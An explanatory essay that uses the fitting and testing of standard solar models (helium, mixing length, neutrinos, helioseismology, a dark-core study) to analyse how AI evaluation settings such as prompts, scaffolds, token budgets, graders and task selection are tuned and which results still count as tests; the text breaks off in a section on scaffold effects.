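# Fitting an AI evaluation to observed behaviour and then testing it: what the standard solar model shows

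## What is fitted and what is tested, in the Sun and in an AI evaluation

Many scientific models contain numbers that theory does not supply. Researchers adjust those numbers until the model reproduces something they have already measured, then test the model against other measurements. Astronomers have modelled the Sun this way since the 1950s. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems also adjust how they run a test, and sometimes they keep adjusting it until it gives a result they already know from elsewhere. The solar case is older and better understood, and it offers a way to think about AI testing.

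### The standard solar model

A standard solar model is a computed history of a star with the mass of the Sun, from a ball of well-mixed gas some 4.6 billion years ago to the present. Its equations balance gravity against pressure at every depth and describe how much energy nuclear reactions release in the core and how that energy reaches the surface. As hydrogen turns into helium in the core, the balance shifts and the star slowly brightens. *Solar structure and evolution* (Christensen-Dalsgaard, 2020), a review of the field, describes the simplifications that usually make a model "standard". Modellers treat the star as a perfect sphere, leave out its rotation, hold its mass constant and use a rough approximation for the churning of gas in its outer layers. They treat the behaviour of the matter (how it absorbs light, how fast its nuclei fuse) in far more detail.

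Astronomers know the Sun's mass, radius and luminosity (the total power of its light) accurately, and they get its age from radioactive dating of meteorites. The calculation also needs two quantities whose values are not known in advance.

One fitted quantity is the initial helium abundance, the fraction of the Sun's mass that was helium at its birth. No instrument can measure it directly, and the surface abundance has changed since then because some of the helium has sunk inward. A kilogram of helium contains fewer particles than a kilogram of hydrogen, so it exerts less pressure at the same temperature and density. A star with more helium therefore needs a hotter, denser core to support itself, and it shines more brightly. A modest change in the starting helium is enough to bring the model to the right luminosity.

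The other is the efficiency of convection. In roughly the outer three tenths of the Sun's radius, hot gas rises and cooler gas sinks, carrying heat outward. This motion is too turbulent for any computer to simulate in detail over billions of years, so modellers use mixing-length theory, in which a parcel of gas travels some distance and then blends with its surroundings. *Toward a Comprehensive Grid of Cepheid Models with MESA* (2024), a paper on stars heavier than the Sun, uses the common definition of this distance as the mixing-length parameter multiplied by the pressure scale height, which is the distance over which the pressure falls by a factor of about 2.7. A larger parameter means more efficient convection, cooler and denser outer layers, and a smaller star, but the theory does not determine the parameter's value.

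Such quantities are free parameters. Astronomers adjust these two, together with the starting amount of heavier elements, until the model at the Sun's present age has the Sun's luminosity, radius and surface composition. They call this calibration. Christensen-Dalsgaard points out that a calibrated model's agreement with the Sun's known luminosity, radius and mass is therefore no evidence that the model is right.

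The finished model also gives the temperature, density and speed of sound at every depth, and the rate at which the core should emit neutrinos, particles that pass through the rest of the Sun almost unhindered. These results are the reason for building the model. The fit used the Sun's luminosity, radius and surface composition, which are not measurements of any of these quantities. Neutrino detectors provide one comparison, and helioseismology, which infers the Sun's interior from its sound-wave oscillations, provides a much more detailed one. A mismatch is a sign that something is wrong in the physics, the simplifications or the data. Because models of other stars use the same physics, testing the solar model also tests stellar theory in general.

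### AI evaluations and their settings

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for outside testers by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an evaluation as a set of tasks presented to a model. The model is typically a large language model, a program that is trained on vast amounts of text and replies in text. The tasks may be exam questions, faulty programs to repair or computer systems to break into. A grader, which may be a rule, a program or a second language model, scores the answers. An evaluation is automated when no person judges the individual answers. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) that a language model often does the scoring in these evaluations.

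The word "model" can mislead readers from astronomy. A solar model is a calculation that represents the Sun, but an AI model is the thing under study, so in this comparison it is closer to the Sun. The counterpart of the solar model is the evaluation, which is an artificial arrangement with adjustable parts. Its results are supposed to show something about how the AI system behaves, or could behave, elsewhere.

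An AI evaluation has many adjustable choices because there is more than one way to use a language model. These choices are the elicitation settings, and elicitation is the work evaluators do after training to draw out what a model can do. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, gives typical examples in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. An evaluator can write a prompt that encourages the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line, generate several answers and keep the best, or put the model inside a scaffold, the surrounding program that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. According to AISI, research has found gains from such techniques comparable to those from using five to twenty times more computation in training.

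The same trained model therefore gets different scores under different settings, mostly for mundane reasons. One such setting is the token budget, which limits how much a model can read and write, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A model working through a long task uses tokens to read files, plan, try something, and repair what went wrong. When the budget runs out, the attempt ends and usually counts as a failure, even if a little more work would have finished the job.

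McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how the token budget affects scores. They ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), with budgets ten to a thousand times the usual ones on the five main benchmarks, and concluded that benchmark scores are "protocol-dependent". AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives some of the numbers. Raising the budget from one million tokens to ten million improved results on software tasks by about 25%. One simulated attack on a computer network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. For the strongest models tested, raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the length of security task they could complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours to 14. But on HealthBench, a test of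 medical conversation, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets and what feedback it receives between them. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers to a task. In one condition, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the other, it was told whether the answer was right and could stop once it was. Repeated submission improved results on every benchmark where they examined it, and feedback that an answer was wrong helped most where it could guide a further search. A score from repeated submissions therefore measures something different from a score from a single submission.

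Scaffolds are harder to isolate, because changing one often changes the tools as well. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds on five models, using questions that call for web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was a plain loop of thinking and acting, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third made the model write a plan before using any tools. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 percentage points. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software defect; counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. For GPT-5.5 the gap was 6 points. The plain loop, which did worst in the 28-point comparison, also had different web tools from the other two, so some of the difference may come from the tools.

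Sometimes the settings hardly matter. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a language model, includes runs of one saved version of the model under three scaffolds and several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. More effort always made the output longer, but it was only loosely related to accuracy. On a benchmark the model had nearly mastered, scores were close under all three scaffolds.

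None of these scores is the single true one. An evaluator who wants to know the most that a determined attacker could get out of a model has reason to choose generous settings, while one who wants to know what ordinary customers will experience has reason to imitate the product. The purpose narrows the choice, but two careful evaluators with the same aim could still write different prompts and stop at different budgets. This remaining freedom is why elicitation settings resemble the free parameters of a solar model.

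### A scale and two weights

A kitchen scale can illustrate the difference between fitting and testing. Suppose the scale has an adjusting screw, and a certified one-kilogram weight reads 960 grams on it. The owner turns the screw until the display shows 1,000. This is fitting, which means adjusting a free parameter (here the position of the screw) until the instrument reproduces a chosen measurement, called the fitting target (here 1,000 grams for the certified weight). The scale now reads correctly for that weight, but it would do so even with a worn spring or a bent plate, as long as the screw could turn far enough.

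Next the owner puts on a three-kilogram weight. The reading could easily be wrong, since a spring that stiffens under load might show 2,900 grams. This is an independent test, meaning a comparison with a measurement that was neither used in the fit nor implied by the measurements that were. If the owner instead switches the display to ounces and the one-kilogram weight reads 35.3, as it should, this does not test the spring, because the scale has only converted a reading that the owner had already adjusted to be right.

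Validation requires evidence that results hold for their intended use, which a passed test alone may not provide. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains an international vocabulary of measurement, distinguishes validation from verification. Verification is objective evidence that an item meets specified requirements, such as a manufacturer's specifications (JCGM, *verification*). For validation, those requirements must also be adequate for an intended use (JCGM, *validation*). JCGM's example is a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which may also be validated for human serum. Similarly, a kitchen scale accurate to five grams may meet its maker's specifications and work well for flour, but it can't usefully weigh two grams of yeast.

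The same vocabulary treats adjustment as an intermediate step. JCGM's entry *adjustment of a measuring system* covers exactly what the owner did with the screw, and according to a note in the entry, the instrument must usually be recalibrated afterwards.

### Two senses of calibration

That warning would puzzle a solar astronomer, who calls the adjusting itself "calibration". JCGM uses "calibration" more narrowly, to mean establishing how an instrument's readings relate to the values of known standards and using that relation to turn later readings into results. By that definition, what astronomers do to a solar model is closer to adjustment.

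A different sense of "calibration" causes more trouble in work on AI. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for her other percentages. Calibration in this sense is a property of stated probabilities, and checking it takes many forecasts and their outcomes. Researchers apply the idea to language models when they ask whether a model is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence.

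"Calibration" can mean adjusting a test to match a known result or stating probabilities that match how often events occur, and either can happen without the other. An evaluator may adjust a test until it gives a success rate of 62%, the rate already observed in practice, while the model under test remains very overconfident about its own answers. A weather forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated without having fitted the forecast to the next day's weather. "Fitting" is therefore the safer word for what astronomers do to a solar model and what evaluators do when they adjust settings to match a known result.

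### Matching what is already known

Evaluators have good reason to check their set-up against published scores. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to check, on a small set of trial items, that their results are broadly consistent with the developer's reported scores or other published evaluations, and to investigate large discrepancies. A discrepancy could mean that a company hosting the model is running it in a degraded state, for instance with a bug in the serving software or with the model's numbers stored at lower precision.

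The published score stops being a test and becomes a fitting target if the evaluator responds to a discrepancy by rewriting the prompt, swapping the scaffold and raising the token budget until the gap closes. This is true even if those changes repaired a real fault.

The same thing can happen with behaviour observed in use. Suppose a company's AI assistant settles 62% of customer requests without human help. An evaluator builds a test from invented requests, and on the first run the assistant settles 48% of them. To match the company's figure, the evaluator revises the instructions, allows the assistant more turns and loosens the grader's criteria until the result reaches 62%. The company now wants to use the next version's score on this test to decide whether to release it. What does the match show, and what else must someone check before relying on the test?

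## How solar models are fitted, and which measurements still test them

The evaluator who moved a success rate from 48% to 62% had three settings to adjust and one number to match. Solar modellers also adjust settings to match observations, but they have written down and automated their procedure, and have spent decades working out which comparisons still test a model after it has been fitted.

### One round of the fit

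A modeller starts by guessing the initial helium abundance, Y₀, and the mixing-length parameter, α. A computer program then simulates a star of one solar mass from its youth to the Sun's present age, about 4.57 billion years, and calculates its luminosity and radius. The first guess almost never reproduces the Sun's measured values.

Monash University's *M4111 Assignment 1* (2011), which asks students to build a solar model, treats the program as two equations that give luminosity and radius in terms of two unknowns, Y₀ and α. The equations are complicated, since each trial means computing billions of years of a star's life, but near the right answer, small changes in the inputs produce nearly proportional changes in the outputs. The modeller can therefore use Newton's method, which means treating the equations as linear, solving them, running the program with the improved values, and repeating.

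First the modeller must find out how strongly luminosity and radius respond to each parameter. *YREC* (2007), which describes a stellar program from Yale, explains how to do this by comparing a reference star with one that has slightly different helium and another that has slightly different α. Christensen-Dalsgaard provides sensitivities for another program, which saves the extra runs. They refer to hydrogen instead of helium, but with the heavier elements held fixed, any decrease in hydrogen is matched by an equal increase in helium. Rearranged, they imply that 1% more hydrogen at the start makes today's star about 6% fainter and 1.5% smaller. A 1% increase in α shrinks the star by about 0.2% and barely changes its luminosity.

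Here is one correction worked through with those sensitivities, starting from an invented guess. Suppose the star begins with 72.0% hydrogen by mass, 26.3% helium and 1.7% heavier elements, with α at 1.80, and suppose it ends up 4% too faint and 1% too large. Let *x* be the percentage change that the hydrogen needs and *a* the percentage change that α needs. Together the two changes must brighten the star by 4% and shrink it by 1%:

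Luminosity: −6.06*x* + 0.06*a* = 4

Radius: −1.49*x* − 0.20*a* = −1

The solution is roughly *x* = −0.57 and *a* = 9.4. Hydrogen falls from 72.0% to 71.6% of the mass, helium rises from 26.3% to 26.7%, and α rises from 1.80 to 1.97. The 0.4-point increase in helium corrects a 4% shortfall in brightness, but it also expands the star by nearly 1%. α therefore has to rise enough to undo that expansion as well as the original error in radius.

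When the modeller runs the program again, the errors will be much smaller but not zero, because the true equations are nonlinear. After five to seven rounds, Christensen-Dalsgaard's models agree with their targets to about one part in ten million. The closeness of this match shows only how many rounds the modeller ran, because the Sun's properties are not known that precisely. For example, the luminosity that *YREC* uses as its target is 0.6% higher than the value the International Astronomical Union adopted in 2015, a difference about 60,000 times larger than the remaining error of the fit.

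### Heavy elements, the third pair

Modelers now also adjust the Sun's starting amount of metals, the astronomers' word for all elements heavier than helium, until the model matches the present ratio of metals to hydrogen at the Sun's surface. Observers work out that ratio from the spectrum of sunlight.

Older models hardly needed this step, because their surface composition stayed almost constant over the Sun's life and the modeller could set the starting metals directly from the measurement. But a model that includes settling, the slow sinking of helium and metals under gravity, must start with more metals than the Sun's surface has today. *The impact of the transport of chemicals and electronic screening* (Deal, Buldgen and colleagues, 2025) compares solar models from two programs. In one standard model, the metal-to-hydrogen ratio had to start at 0.0209 to end at the observed 0.0181,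 while helium at the surface fell from 26.6% of the mass to 23.6%.

There are now three equations in three unknowns, but the arithmetic is otherwise the same. *Alive and well* (Serenelli, 2016), a short review of the field, pairs α with the radius, starting helium with the luminosity, and starting metals with the surface ratio. These pairings are only rough, because each adjustment changes all three targets. Serenelli also explains that modellers try to stop at three parameters because a standard model should have as few free parameters as possible, each tied fairly directly to an observation, so that it leaves little room for subjective choice.

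### Counting parameters and targets

Two adjustable numbers can nearly always be set to match two measured values, and three can match three, for the same reason that two straight lines cross at one point unless they are parallel. Fitting a solar model can fail only if the equations have no solution, or if the solution is physically impossible, such as a negative amount of helium. Either failure would count heavily against the model. A successful fit is no evidence for the model, because the match would have happened whether or not the physics was right.

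This is easier to see when one fewer parameter is fitted. For *The Aarhus Red Giants Challenge I* (2019), a comparison of several stellar programs, the participants fixed the starting hydrogen at 70% and adjusted only α until the model had the Sun's radius. The luminosity, which they had not fitted, came out about 20% too high. The organisers expected this, since they only wanted a common setting for convection. But adjusting the hydrogen as well could have removed the whole excess. By Christensen-Dalsgaard's sensitivities, this would take about 72% hydrogen, with α lowered by roughly a fifth to keep the radius right. The obvious error in luminosity would then have become a change of two percentage points in the starting hydrogen, which no one can measure.

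A match is informative when a model has fewer adjustable parameters than targets. Deal and colleagues tried a version in which α was not adjustable, and detailed three-dimensional simulations of the gas near the surfaces of stars set its value at each stage of the Sun's life. That left two adjustable parameters for three targets, yet the model still matched the Sun's luminosity and radius to about one part in a thousand. By the sensitivities above, a 10% error in α would have changed the radius by about 2%, so a poor simulation could easily have given a star of the wrong size.

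Deal and colleagues wanted their usual precision of one part in 100,000, so they then freed a different parameter, which controls how far mixing extends beyond the edge of the convection zone. That made the number of parameters equal to the number of targets again, so the final improvement in the fit was no longer evidence for the model. Christensen-Dalsgaard describes a similar practice, in which modellers take α from simulations and multiply it by a correction factor to get the exact solar radius. The correction guarantees the match, so the informative result is that the factor is close to one.

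### A Sun with a dark centre

Bellinger and Caplan (2025), in *The Sun's Dark Core*, show how strange a solar model can be and still fit observations. They asked whether the Sun could contain a compact lump of dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity astronomers detect in galaxies. They placed a point mass at the centre of a solar model. It gave off no light, took in no gas and affected the rest of the star only through its gravity. They tried masses from a hundred-millionth to a hundredth of the Sun's mass, the largest being about ten times the mass of Jupiter.

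For each dark core, they repeated the fit, adjusting the starting helium, the starting metals and α. Every model matched the Sun's luminosity and radius at the Sun's age to within one part in ten million. A heavier core needed less starting helium and a larger α. The helium is probably lower because the core's gravity squeezes the surrounding gas, so the star needs less helium to shine as brightly as the Sun. For the lightest core, the fitted helium and α were within one part in ten thousand of the standard values. Even the larger shifts don't by themselves show that a model is wrong, because neither quantity has been measured directly.

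Refitting each model is the correct procedure. Troitsky (2026) explains in the review *Searches for new particle physics by methods of classical and neutrino astronomy* that a new way of losing energy changes the starting composition that the fit requires. If a modeller added the new process but kept the old composition, the model would no longer match the Sun's luminosity, and part of the difference would be an artefact of the missing refit. However, refitting also makes any change to the model harder to detect, because the free parameters absorb part of its effect and only the rest shows up in the other measurements.

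Bellinger and Caplan found that neutrino measurements rule out only the heaviest dark core, which has about 1% of the Sun's mass. They note that this makes sense because the fit forces every model to produce one solar luminosity from nuclear reactions.

Sound waves are much more sensitive. A dark core above about a hundred-thousandth of the Sun's mass, or three Earth masses, would shift the frequencies of the Sun's oscillations by more than the measurement error. But this shift is the difference between a model with a dark core and one without, and the model without one already misses the observed frequencies by typically about 0.5 microhertz, while the measurement uncertainty is about 0.01 microhertz. The calculated shift therefore does not prove that the Sun has no heavier dark core.

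Adding a dark core about as heavy as Jupiter even improved the solar model's fit to the measurements. Bellinger and Caplan measured the disagreement using reduced chi-squared, which is near 1 when the model's errors are no larger than measurement uncertainty explains. It was 2,633 for the standard model and 308 for the model with the Jupiter-mass core. The bottom of the convection zone was seven standard errors too far out in the standard model, but within one standard error of its measured position in the model with the core.

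They do not conclude that the Sun contains a dark core. They point out that a model usually improves when it gains a free parameter, and that this one may mimic a more ordinary effect. In the model, metals sink quickly towards the dark core and make the centre metal-rich, but the real Sun might have acquired a metal-rich centre as it formed. They think fitting existing data is probably not enough, and that the model should also make testable predictions.

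A Sun with a dark core would have mixed modes, oscillations that behave like sound waves near the surface and like buoyancy waves deep inside. Observers have not seen any in the Sun. If mixed modes are strong enough to detect, their absence rules out dark cores above a hundred-thousandth of the Sun's mass, but no one can yet calculate how strong they should be. Pure buoyancy waves would provide a clearer test. In the standard model their periods are about 25 minutes apart, and a Jupiter-mass dark core would shrink that spacing to about one minute. Precise measurements of these waves could reveal a core of only a ten-millionth of the Sun's mass, less than three times the mass of the Moon, but decades of searching have produced no confirmed detection of the waves.

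### Ranking the remaining tests

Most of the useful tests come from helioseismology. The Sun oscillates in thousands of patterns at once, and Serenelli reports that their frequencies have been measured to about one part in 100,000. Sound waves with different patterns turn back at different depths, so researchers can combine their frequencies to work out the speed of sound layer by layer. They can also use these data to find where the convection zone ends and how much helium it contains. Neutrinos provide a second kind of test. *After 60 years, here comes the Sun* (Cabrera, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares how precisely the standard model predicts each type of solar neutrino with how precisely detectors have measured it.

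The table ranks these tests by how much of each result the fit already determines, with the most independent test at the top.

| Measurement | Standard model | Observation | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of sound at each depth | Differs from the Sun by about 0.5% | Known to about 0.005% | Bellinger and Caplan |
| Boron-8 neutrinos | Prediction less precise than the measurement | Total agrees with the prediction | Cabrera and colleagues |
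| Bottom of the convection zone, as a fraction of the Sun's radius | 0.726 | 0.713 ± 0.001 | Deal and colleagues (model), Serenelli (observation) |
| Helium at the surface, by mass | 23.6% | 24.85% ± 0.34% | Deal and colleagues (model), Serenelli (observation) |
| pp neutrinos | Predicted to about 0.6% | Measured to about 10% | Cabrera and colleagues |

The sound-speed profile comes first because it consists of many values, and three adjustable numbers are too few to control them all. The model's error of half a percent throughout the Sun is impressive for a star whose interior no one has seen, but it is still a hundred times the uncertainty of the measurement. However, the profile that Bellinger and Caplan used is not wholly independent of the theory it tests, because it comes from a method that starts with a standard solar model and works out how the real Sun must differ from it.

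Boron-8 neutrinos come from a rare side branch of the Sun's fusion reactions. According to Christensen-Dalsgaard, that branch supplies only about 0.02% of the Sun's luminosity, so matching the luminosity puts almost no direct limit on it. The fit does limit it indirectly, by roughly setting the core temperature. But the boron-8 flux rises as about the 24th power of the central temperature, so a core just 1% hotter would emit about 27% more of these neutrinos. A temperature error too small to notice when fitting the luminosity can therefore cause a large error in the predicted flux. The weak part of the test is the prediction, because it depends on nuclear reaction rates that physicists know only approximately.

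The depth of the convection zone is less independent, because α affects it. Christensen-Dalsgaard compared models that used quite different theories of convection but were all fitted to the Sun's radius. Their convection zones all ended close to the measured depth. The depth still tests the models, but mainly their treatment of the layers underneath, including how strongly the gas there absorbs radiation.

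Surface helium is even less independent of the fitted quantities. Fitting the luminosity largely determines how much helium the model starts with, and the surface value is that amount minus whatever has sunk, so the comparison mostly tests settling. It was almost useless for detecting dark cores because nearly all of Bellinger and Caplan's models had about the same surface helium, including the one in which the bottom of the convection zone moved by several standard errors.

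Comparing models with and without settling shows why one test is seldom enough. Deal and colleagues also fitted models without settling to the same three targets, with the same precision. In one of them, the convection zone ended at 0.741 of the Sun's radius and the surface was 25.7% helium. The model with settling is better on depth, but the model without it is slightly better on helium, where the measured value lies between the two. Neither model passes both tests, partly, perhaps, because astronomers still dispute the surface metal abundance used as a target.

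The pp neutrinos come from the first step of the main fusion chain, in which two protons join, and make up more than 90% of the neutrinos the Sun emits. The model's prediction for them is good to 0.6%. Cabrera and colleagues explain that it is this precise because the model has been fitted to the Sun's luminosity.

A short calculation gives nearly the same answer without any model of the Sun's interior. Turning four hydrogen nuclei into one helium nucleus releases two neutrinos and 26.73 MeV (million electronvolts, a unit of energy), or about 13 MeV for each neutrino. Dividing the energy of the sunlight that reaches each square centimetre each second at the Earth's distance by 13 MeV gives about 65 billion neutrinos, most of them pp neutrinos. The model's prediction is therefore close to a unit conversion of the solar brightness it was fitted to, and measuring these neutrinos does little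 to test the rest of the model.

The comparison still tests something because, as Troitsky notes, the link between luminosity and neutrinos assumes that the Sun burns steadily and loses no significant energy in an unseen form. Energy released in the core takes tens of thousands of years to emerge as sunlight, while neutrinos reach the Earth in about eight minutes. A precise measurement of pp neutrinos would therefore show whether the core is producing energy today at the rate that today's sunlight implies. It would show much less about the temperature or composition of the interior, which the solar model is meant to describe.

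### The missing neutrinos

The most famous test of the solar model appeared to fail for about thirty years. In the 1960s Raymond Davis set out to detect solar neutrinos with a large underground tank of fluid containing chlorine, and John Bahcall calculated how many he should find. Davis found far fewer. Detectors that used other methods, first Kamiokande in Japan and then experiments with gallium, confirmed the shortage, which physicists called the solar neutrino problem.

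An error in the solar model was an obvious possible explanation for the neutrino shortfall. Davis's detector responded mainly to boron-8 neutrinos, and their number depends so steeply on temperature that a core about 3% cooler would emit only half as many. Serenelli recalls that many researchers tried to change the model to lower its boron-8 flux.

Helioseismology made that explanation much harder to believe. The square of the speed of sound in the Sun's interior is roughly proportional to the temperature divided by the average mass of a gas particle. If nothing else changed, a core 3% cooler would carry sound about 1.5% more slowly, and the standard model matched the measured speeds more closely than that. Modellers cannot freely adjust the composition to offset the lower temperature, because a fitted model must still end up with the Sun's luminosity and radius. According to Serenelli, the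 agreement between the standard model and the measured sound speeds finally convinced almost everyone to look for the answer in the physics of neutrinos.

The decisive evidence came in the early 2000s from the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory (SNO) in Canada. Neutrinos come in three types, and the Sun produces only one of them, the electron neutrino. The chlorine and gallium detectors responded only to that type, and Kamiokande responded mainly to it. SNO used heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. Any type of neutrino can break a deuterium nucleus apart, but only electron neutrinos cause another reaction in heavy water. The experimenters could therefore count all the arriving neutrinos and separately count the electron neutrinos.

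The total across all neutrino types agreed with the solar model's prediction for boron-8. Fewer electron neutrinos arrived than predicted because some had changed type on their way to the detector. The KamLAND experiment in Japan then found the same behaviour in antineutrinos from nuclear reactors, so the effect does not depend on the Sun.

So the prediction had been right. The earlier comparisons had tested it together with the assumption that electron neutrinos remain electron neutrinos on their way to Earth, and that assumption was wrong. The prediction was persuasive in the end because Bahcall and his fellow modellers had not lowered it to match the detectors. If they had added a fourth adjustable number, such as an arbitrary reduction in the core temperature, and set it from the chlorine results, the model would have agreed with Davis's measurements for decades, until SNO's total contradicted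 it.

Some circularity remained even after SNO. Physicists must know how readily neutrinos change type to work out how many the Sun emits from the number of electron neutrinos a detector catches, and their best estimates of this drew partly on measurements of solar neutrinos. Cabrera and colleagues describe how reactor experiments are reducing that dependence. In June 2026 the JUNO experiment in China published values based on less than 60 days of data from reactor antineutrinos. These values are more precise than the earlier combined estimate, which included six decades of solar measurements. Physicists can now correct for neutrinos changing type on their way from the Sun by relying almost entirely on evidence from sources on Earth.

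### When a test becomes a target

Modellers sometimes have good reasons to fit a model to a measurement that could have tested it. *Evolutionary tracks and isochrones for low- and intermediate-mass stars* describes a large collection of stellar models whose settings are based partly on the Sun. One setting controls how far convective gas overshoots the edge of the convection zone. The modellers first set it to 0.7, then lowered it to 0.25, which brought the bottom of the convection zone to about the depth measured by helioseismology. The final model reproduces the Sun's luminosity, radius and convection-zone depth, but the depth was a test only of the first version, because the modellers adjusted the final one to match it.

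The standard models of Deal and colleagues end with about 80 times too much lithium at the surface, a clear failure. Real stars have additional mixing that carries lithium down to layers hot enough to destroy it, so in some models Deal and colleagues added such mixing, with an adjustable depth or strength, and made the observed lithium a fourth target. Those models match the observed lithium by construction, so it no longer tests them either.

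The measurements outside the fit show which predictions the change improved and which it made worse. In one program's models, surface helium rose from 23.6% to about 24.3%, much nearer the observed value, while the bottom of the convection zone moved slightly further from its observed position. Additional mixing also tends to make models predict fewer neutrinos from the CNO cycle, a minor fusion process that uses carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, than the Borexino detector in Italy has measured. Adding a parameter and a target together is a reasonable way to improve a model, provided that other measurements are kept out of the fit to test the result.

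Some recent models are fitted to more of the measurements, which leaves far fewer to test them. For *A core-sensitive mixed f/g mode of the Sun predicted by wave topology* (2025), Le Saux, Leclerc and colleagues needed a realistic solar model in which to simulate waves that reach the core. They fitted it to targets that included the luminosity, radius and surface metals, and also the surface helium, the depth of the convection zone and the sound-speed profile. A program adjusted four parameters to minimise the total disagreement with these targets.

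The paper's main text presents the model's excellent agreement with the Sun's oscillation frequencies as confirmation that it describes the Sun accurately. An appendix explains that the agreement is "the result of using the sound speed profile for the calibration". Researchers had inferred that profile from oscillation frequencies. The agreement shows that the fitting program worked and that the model is realistic enough for the simulation, but it is very weak evidence that the physics in the model is right.

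A measurement used as a fitting target can still count against a model if the fitted model misses it. Four parameters cannot match a whole profile exactly, so the fit was a compromise that left the luminosity 0.8% too low and the surface helium abundance 2% too high. Le Saux and colleagues had a better check on their main result, the existence of a particular wave with a period of about an hour. They looked for the same wave in two other solar models, one of them a standard model from 1996, and found it in both.

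Martínez-Miravé and Tamborra (2025), in *Neutrinos from stars in the Milky Way*, used a similar list of targets to prepare models of stars throughout the galaxy. They fitted two versions of the Sun, one with over a quarter more metal at the surface than the other, then checked the neutrinos from the main fusion chain against observation. Both versions passed, but neither was likely to fail, because both had been fitted to the Sun's luminosity and pp neutrinos dominate that chain's neutrino output.

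A modeller can also leave a measurement out of the fit because the model would not match it. *Toward a Comprehensive Grid of Cepheid Models with MESA I* excludes surface helium, the depth of the convection zone and the sound-speed profile from its targets, explaining that its solar model cannot reproduce them with the chosen surface composition. All three remain available as tests, and the model fails them. For a model fitted to all three, the main tests remaining in the present data are the boron-8 and CNO neutrinos.

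## Listing what an AI evaluation adjusts and what it is matched to

A solar modeller adjusts three numbers to match three measurements. An AI evaluation has more to list, and evaluators often leave much of it out. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real faults in open-source software, and found that only 61 of the leaderboard's 134 entries carried a single usable label for the model. Of the academic papers that *Frontier Lag* (2026) covers in full text, 18.4% gave the date of the evaluation. To judge a match, readers need to know what the evaluator could change and which result the evaluator was trying to reproduce.

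### The settings and how each moves a score

The evaluator first chooses the wording of the prompt and the sampling settings. The main sampling setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each next token. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, an essay from a research group that runs many benchmarks, compares four popular programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Each program uses a different prompt, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one model, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove this variation, partly because how a hosting company groups requests can change the output.

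Reasoning effort usually raises both scores and costs, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* guidance says this trade-off can be especially sharp in advanced mathematics. Epoch AI found that one hosting company was not receiving the chosen effort level from an intermediary service, so the model performed the same at all three levels. The list should therefore include the choice of host and connection. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-percentage-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own programming interface and the standard one.

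Liu and colleagues found that, among models on the SWE-bench leaderboard with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 34% to 63% across nine scaffolds. By comparison, the top thirty entries on the whole leaderboard span only 8.8 points. Different teams submitted the entries at different times, so the scaffold may not explain the whole gap between a model's scores. Even repeat entries with the same scaffold and model differed by a median of 5.4 points.

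If the model attempts each task several times, the evaluator must decide how to turn the results into a score. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each of five independent attempts. Its average success rate is 30%, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 83%, and the chance that most of them succeed is 16%. The 83% is the relevant score for an attacker who can keep trying, and the 30% for a customer who asks once.

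The token budget is the best-studied resource limit. In AISI's tests of narrow cybersecurity tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only with a budget of at least ten million tokens. Limits on computer memory and time can also cut an attempt short when the model writes and runs its own programs.

A grader can change a model's score even when the model's behaviour stays the same. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, used a language model to judge whether other models had refused a request, then compared its judgements with those of a simpler method that looks for key phrases. The simpler method would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

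The last setting is the choice of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the top ten entries all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, and their average score was 77%. If an evaluator kept only the other 164 tasks, the average would fall to about 62%, even though every system's answers were the same. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) recommends a similar selection to save money, keeping only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier systems solved. This typically removes 44% to 70% of the tasks and preserves the systems' ranking well, but Ndzomga advises against reporting raw scores from the smaller set.

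### How much the scaffold matters

Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most influential part of the set-up on benchmarks where a model must act over many steps. Experiments in 2026 gave different estimates of how large its effect is.

Starace's comparison of scaffolds on the GAIA benchmark found that the choice of scaffold had a large effect. Starace registered the hypotheses in advance and planned three attempts at each of 53 easier and 86 harder questions for every combination of three scaffolds and five models. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. GAIA's scoring program marked the answers, and all the models ran with reasoning mode off.

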